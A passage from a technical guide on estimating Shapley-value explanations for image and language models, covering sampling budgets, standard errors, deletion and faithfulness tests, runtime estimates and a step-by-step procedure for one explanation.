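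A reference that is accurate enough for judging short runs may still be too noisy for small values. Suppose the values of 196 patches sum to 1 and each patch's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier calculations for random orders. A million evaluations are enough for about 5,100 orders, which gives a standard error of 0.0007, or 14 per cent of the average patch's value. If both runs use the same settings, the reference also shares any bias in the short run that doesn't shrink with the budget, such as the effect of a penalty in the regression.

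KernelSHAP's estimates can keep improving well past the usual number of evaluations. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) introduces ViT Shapley, a trained network that estimates the values of all 196 image patches in one forward pass. It was as accurate as KernelSHAP run for roughly 120,000 evaluations, about 50 times the SHAP library's default for this many patches. Training it took 0.8 days on a dataset of everyday photographs and 2.5 days on X-rays. At 1,000 evaluations a second, a KernelSHAP run of that length takes two minutes, so training on the photographs would save time overall after about 580 explanations.

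### Comparing two estimates on fresh coalitions

We can find out which of two estimates is closer to the exact values without knowing those values. Let L(φ̂) be the average squared error when the estimates φ̂ predict the values of coalitions drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. The exact values φ minimise L among all values with the correct total. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* proves that L bounds the distance from φ. For a single input, the bound is an equality:

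‖φ̂ − φ‖² = 2H [ L(φ̂) − L(φ) ], where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1).

The equality holds for every estimate that satisfies efficiency, because the regression then penalises errors equally in every direction. L(φ) is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract one estimate's formula from another's. The two estimates' squared errors therefore differ by 2H times the difference between their prediction errors, and 2H is about 11.7 for 196 patches.

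In the ReLU example, 2H is 3. The average squared prediction error over the six coalitions is 0.167 for Rescale's values of 2, 1 and −1, and 0.130 for RevealCancel's values of 5/3, 5/6 and −1/2. Multiplying the difference by 3 gives 0.111, which equals the difference between their squared errors against the Shapley values, 0.167 and 0.056.

In a large game, we would estimate the prediction errors from a sample of coalitions that neither method used, because a method would appear too accurate on coalitions it had already fitted. Unlike repeated runs, this test detects bias. For example, it can show that a penalty which removed small values made an explanation worse. However, L(φ) may be much larger than the difference we are looking for, so separating two good estimates can take many evaluations. The test also doesn't measure how large either error is, so the paper doesn't use it to measure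 accuracy, but recommends it for choosing between trained explainers.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests mask the players in order of attribution, and insertion tests reveal them in that order. As in the tests on scanned documents, a low deletion score and a high insertion score are good. Both scores depend only on the ranking. In the ReLU example, the exact values, Rescale's values and RevealCancel's values all rank a above b and b above c, so all three get identical scores.

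Faithfulness is meant to test the size of the attributions as well. It is the correlation, across random sets of players, between the fall in output when a set is masked and the sum of that set's attributions. The table shows some of the paper's results for a vision transformer on 1,000 photographs.

| Explanation | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.951 | 0.951 | – |
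| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.680 |
| Masking one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.140 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 |

RISE scores each patch by averaging the model's output over random masks that keep that patch. ViT Shapley scored best on all three measures, but its lead in faithfulness was very small. Grad-CAM reached a faithfulness score of 0.680 even though its insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking.

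A likely explanation is that faithfulness is computed across masks of all sizes. Masking more patches usually lowers the predicted probability, and it also raises the sum of the masked attributions if most of them are positive. A map that gave every patch the same positive value could therefore score well. Results for classes that aren't in the picture support this explanation. Masking patches tends to raise the probability of these classes, and for them Grad-CAM and RISE scored −0.672 and −0.681, while ViT Shapley scored 0.672. Comparing only masks of the same size, as the sensitivity-n test does, removes this effect.

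The masking method also favours some explanations. The tests used a classifier fine-tuned to handle missing patches, and ViT Shapley estimates values for that same classifier. RISE and the one-patch method set pixels to zero instead, so they measured a somewhat different game. This difference may explain some of ViT Shapley's advantage. In a test with a classifier retrained on masked images, several other methods beat ViT Shapley at deletion, probably because the shape of the masked area revealed the object.

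Deletion tests are useful for someone who wants to know which patches to mask to change a prediction. They can't show that an estimate is close to the Shapley values, and a better deletion score isn't evidence that a larger sampling budget was worthwhile.

### What the default budgets buy

The default budgets in the SHAP and Captum libraries are easier to compare if we divide the number of evaluations by the number of players, which gives the number of random orders each budget would cover.

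| Default | Evaluations for 196 patches | In orders | Evaluations for 50,176 pixels | In orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP in SHAP: 2d + 2,048 coalitions | 2,440 | 12 | 102,400 | 2 |
| PartitionExplainer in SHAP: 500 evaluations | 500 | 2.6 | 500 | 0.01 |
| Shapley Value Sampling in Captum: 25 orders | 4,900 | 25 | 1.25 million | 25 |

A fixed budget of 2,048 coalitions is enough for about ten orderings of the patches, but only 4 per cent of one ordering of the pixels. PartitionExplainer can still return a map of the pixels with 500 evaluations because it leaves most regions undivided.

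To see how accurate these budgets are, recall that the players' variances along a random order sum to at most 1 if the output rises from 0 to 1 and adding a player never lowers it. With N evaluations we can afford N/d orders, so the squared standard error, averaged over the players, is at most 1/N. The typical standard error is therefore at most 1/√N, however many players there are. But the average value is 1/d, so the standard error as a multiple of the average value is at most

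d / √N.

For Captum's default with 196 patches, this limit is 196/70, or 2.8 times the average value. For 50,176 pixels, it is 45 times the average, even though the budget is 256 times as large. Using the same 4,900 evaluations on 16 large patches would reduce it to 0.23 times the average. Real errors are usually smaller, because the limit is for the case where a single player causes the whole rise in each order. Paired regression can reduce them further. At the default budgets, most individual patch values are probably still too noisy to interpret, but a patch with a value of 0.1 would stand out.

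When KernelSHAP treats each pixel as a separate feature, a paired regression needs at least 100,350 coalitions for a unique solution. The default provides only 2 per cent more than that, so the estimates are likely to be very unstable. The regression matrix alone would take about 20 gigabytes of memory.

### Converting a budget into time

If a processor takes t seconds for a batch of b inputs, evaluating m coalitions with B background samples takes about m × B × t/b seconds. For example, a processor that takes 100 milliseconds for a batch of 64 inputs spends about 1.6 milliseconds on the forward pass for each input. Mitchell and colleagues measured about that speed for ResNet50 on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017. One explanation took 25,700 passes and about 40 seconds.

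The BERT experiment used a newer processor but took 17 milliseconds per coalition. A single forward pass takes about that long, which suggests that the software evaluated coalitions one at a time. Larger batches might have made the experiment several times faster. The next table uses both speeds.

| Coalitions | 1.6 ms, one baseline | 1.6 ms, 100 background samples | 17 ms, one baseline | 17 ms, 100 background samples |
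|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,440 | 4 seconds | 6.5 minutes | 41 seconds | 69 minutes |
| 4,900 | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 83 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| 20,000 | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| 120,000 | 3.2 minutes | 5.3 hours | 34 minutes | 2.4 days |

The size of the background set often affects running time more than the network's speed does. Evaluating 120,000 coalitions with a single baseline takes less time than evaluating 2,440 coalitions with 100 background samples.

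### Splitting passes between coalitions and background samples

If software uses a fixed background of B rows drawn at random from the data, the estimate has errors from two sources, the choice of orders or coalitions and the choice of rows. For random orders, the variance of one player's estimate is

P/n + R/B + I/(nB).

n is the number of orders, B is the number of rows, P is the variance between orders after averaging over all rows, R is the variance between rows after averaging over all orders, and I is the remaining variance. For a fixed product nB, the best split has n/B = P/R. The P/n and R/B terms can be reduced only by adding orders and rows, respectively.

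Suppose the data behind the ReLU example are half (0, 0, 0) and half (1, 1, 1), and we can use at most 200 combinations of an order and a row. For player a, P is 0.035 and R is 0.840, so the best split uses about 24 times as many rows as orders.

| Orders | Background rows | Variance for a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same 200 | 0.039 |
| 2 | the same 100 | 0.026 |
| 4 | the same 50 | 0.026 |
| 20 | the same 10 | 0.086 |
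| 200 | the same 1 | 0.84 |
| 200 | a new one for each order | 0.0045 |

The best split with shared rows has almost six times the variance of the method described earlier, which draws a new row for every order. If the software requires a fixed background, two short experiments show whether to use the next passes for more coalitions or more background rows. We repeat the run several times with the same background and different coalitions, and then with the same coalitions and different backgrounds. More coalitions help if the results vary more in the first experiment, and more rows help if they vary more in the second.

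*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures how the size of the background affects the stability of KernelSHAP's rankings. Of 435 pairs of features, 47 had an unstable ranking with 50 background samples and 18 with 200, which requires four times as many passes. Retraining the network had a much larger effect, with 380 of the 435 pairs unstable across 20 networks. More passes are worthwhile for explaining one particular network, but they can't make the ranking hold for another network trained on the same data.

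A language model that samples its output adds a third source of error, because the same coalition can get a different value each time it is evaluated. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats documents as players and values a coalition by the quality of a summary written from it. The paper tested one to four summaries per coalition and one to four evaluations per summary, repeating each combination six times. One summary with three or four evaluations achieved much of the reduction in variance with a moderate response time, and further evaluations helped less and less. Repeating evaluations makes most sense when there are few enough documents to evaluate every coalition. In a larger game, it is usually better to use a model call on a new coalition than to repeat an old one, because a new coalition also reduces the sampling error.

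### A procedure for one explanation

The following steps use random orders, whose standard errors are the simplest to estimate. The example is a photograph divided into 196 patches, with a single grey baseline and a budget of 32,000 passes, which take about 50 seconds at 1.6 milliseconds each.

1. **Choose the players and the masking.** Decide what the explanation needs to distinguish, then check the limit d/√N. For 196 patches, it is 1.1 times the average value, which is too high to read individual patches. Merging them into 49 blocks of four lowers it to 0.27. The blocks define a different game, so this choice belongs in the report along with the baseline.

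2. **Run a pilot in independent batches.** Pair each order with its reverse, and treat the average of the two as one sample. With several background rows, draw a new row for each pair and use it for both orders. Twenty pairs take about 1,960 evaluations for 49 blocks.

3. **Estimate the standard error of each player.** Divide the standard deviation of the 20 pair averages by √20. A block that matters only in rare coalitions may show no scatter in the pilot, so a standard error near zero isn't proof of accuracy.

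4. **Forecast the full run.** If the largest standard error is 0.02 and we want 0.005, we need 16 times as many evaluations, or about 31,000, which just fits the budget. Fan and colleagues, like Covert and Lee, compare the largest standard error with the range of the estimates to decide when to stop, which suits a heat map. To identify the top three blocks, it is better to continue until the gap between the third and fourth is several times its own standard error.

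5. **Check for bias.** Run a second estimator, such as paired KernelSHAP, and see whether the two differ by more than their standard errors allow. If they do, fresh coalitions can show which is closer. For an estimator that doesn't satisfy efficiency, first divide the missing or excess total equally among the players. Chen and colleagues note that this correction always brings the estimates closer to the exact values.

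6. **Stop, or report the uncertainty.** An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side covers one player's value about 95 per cent of the time, so two or three of the 49 intervals will typically miss. Using 3.3 standard errors covers all 49 at once with about the same confidence. If the budget runs out first, publish the wider intervals and leave blocks unranked when the data can't separate them.

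When most players have almost no effect, the pilot can also help decide how to divide the remaining passes among the players. Chen and colleagues tested estimators on a tree model with 280 features. The ones that converged fastest sampled each feature separately and gave more samples to features with a high variance. These estimators don't save evaluations by sharing them along an order, and paired KernelSHAP converged faster on models with 10 and 79 features.
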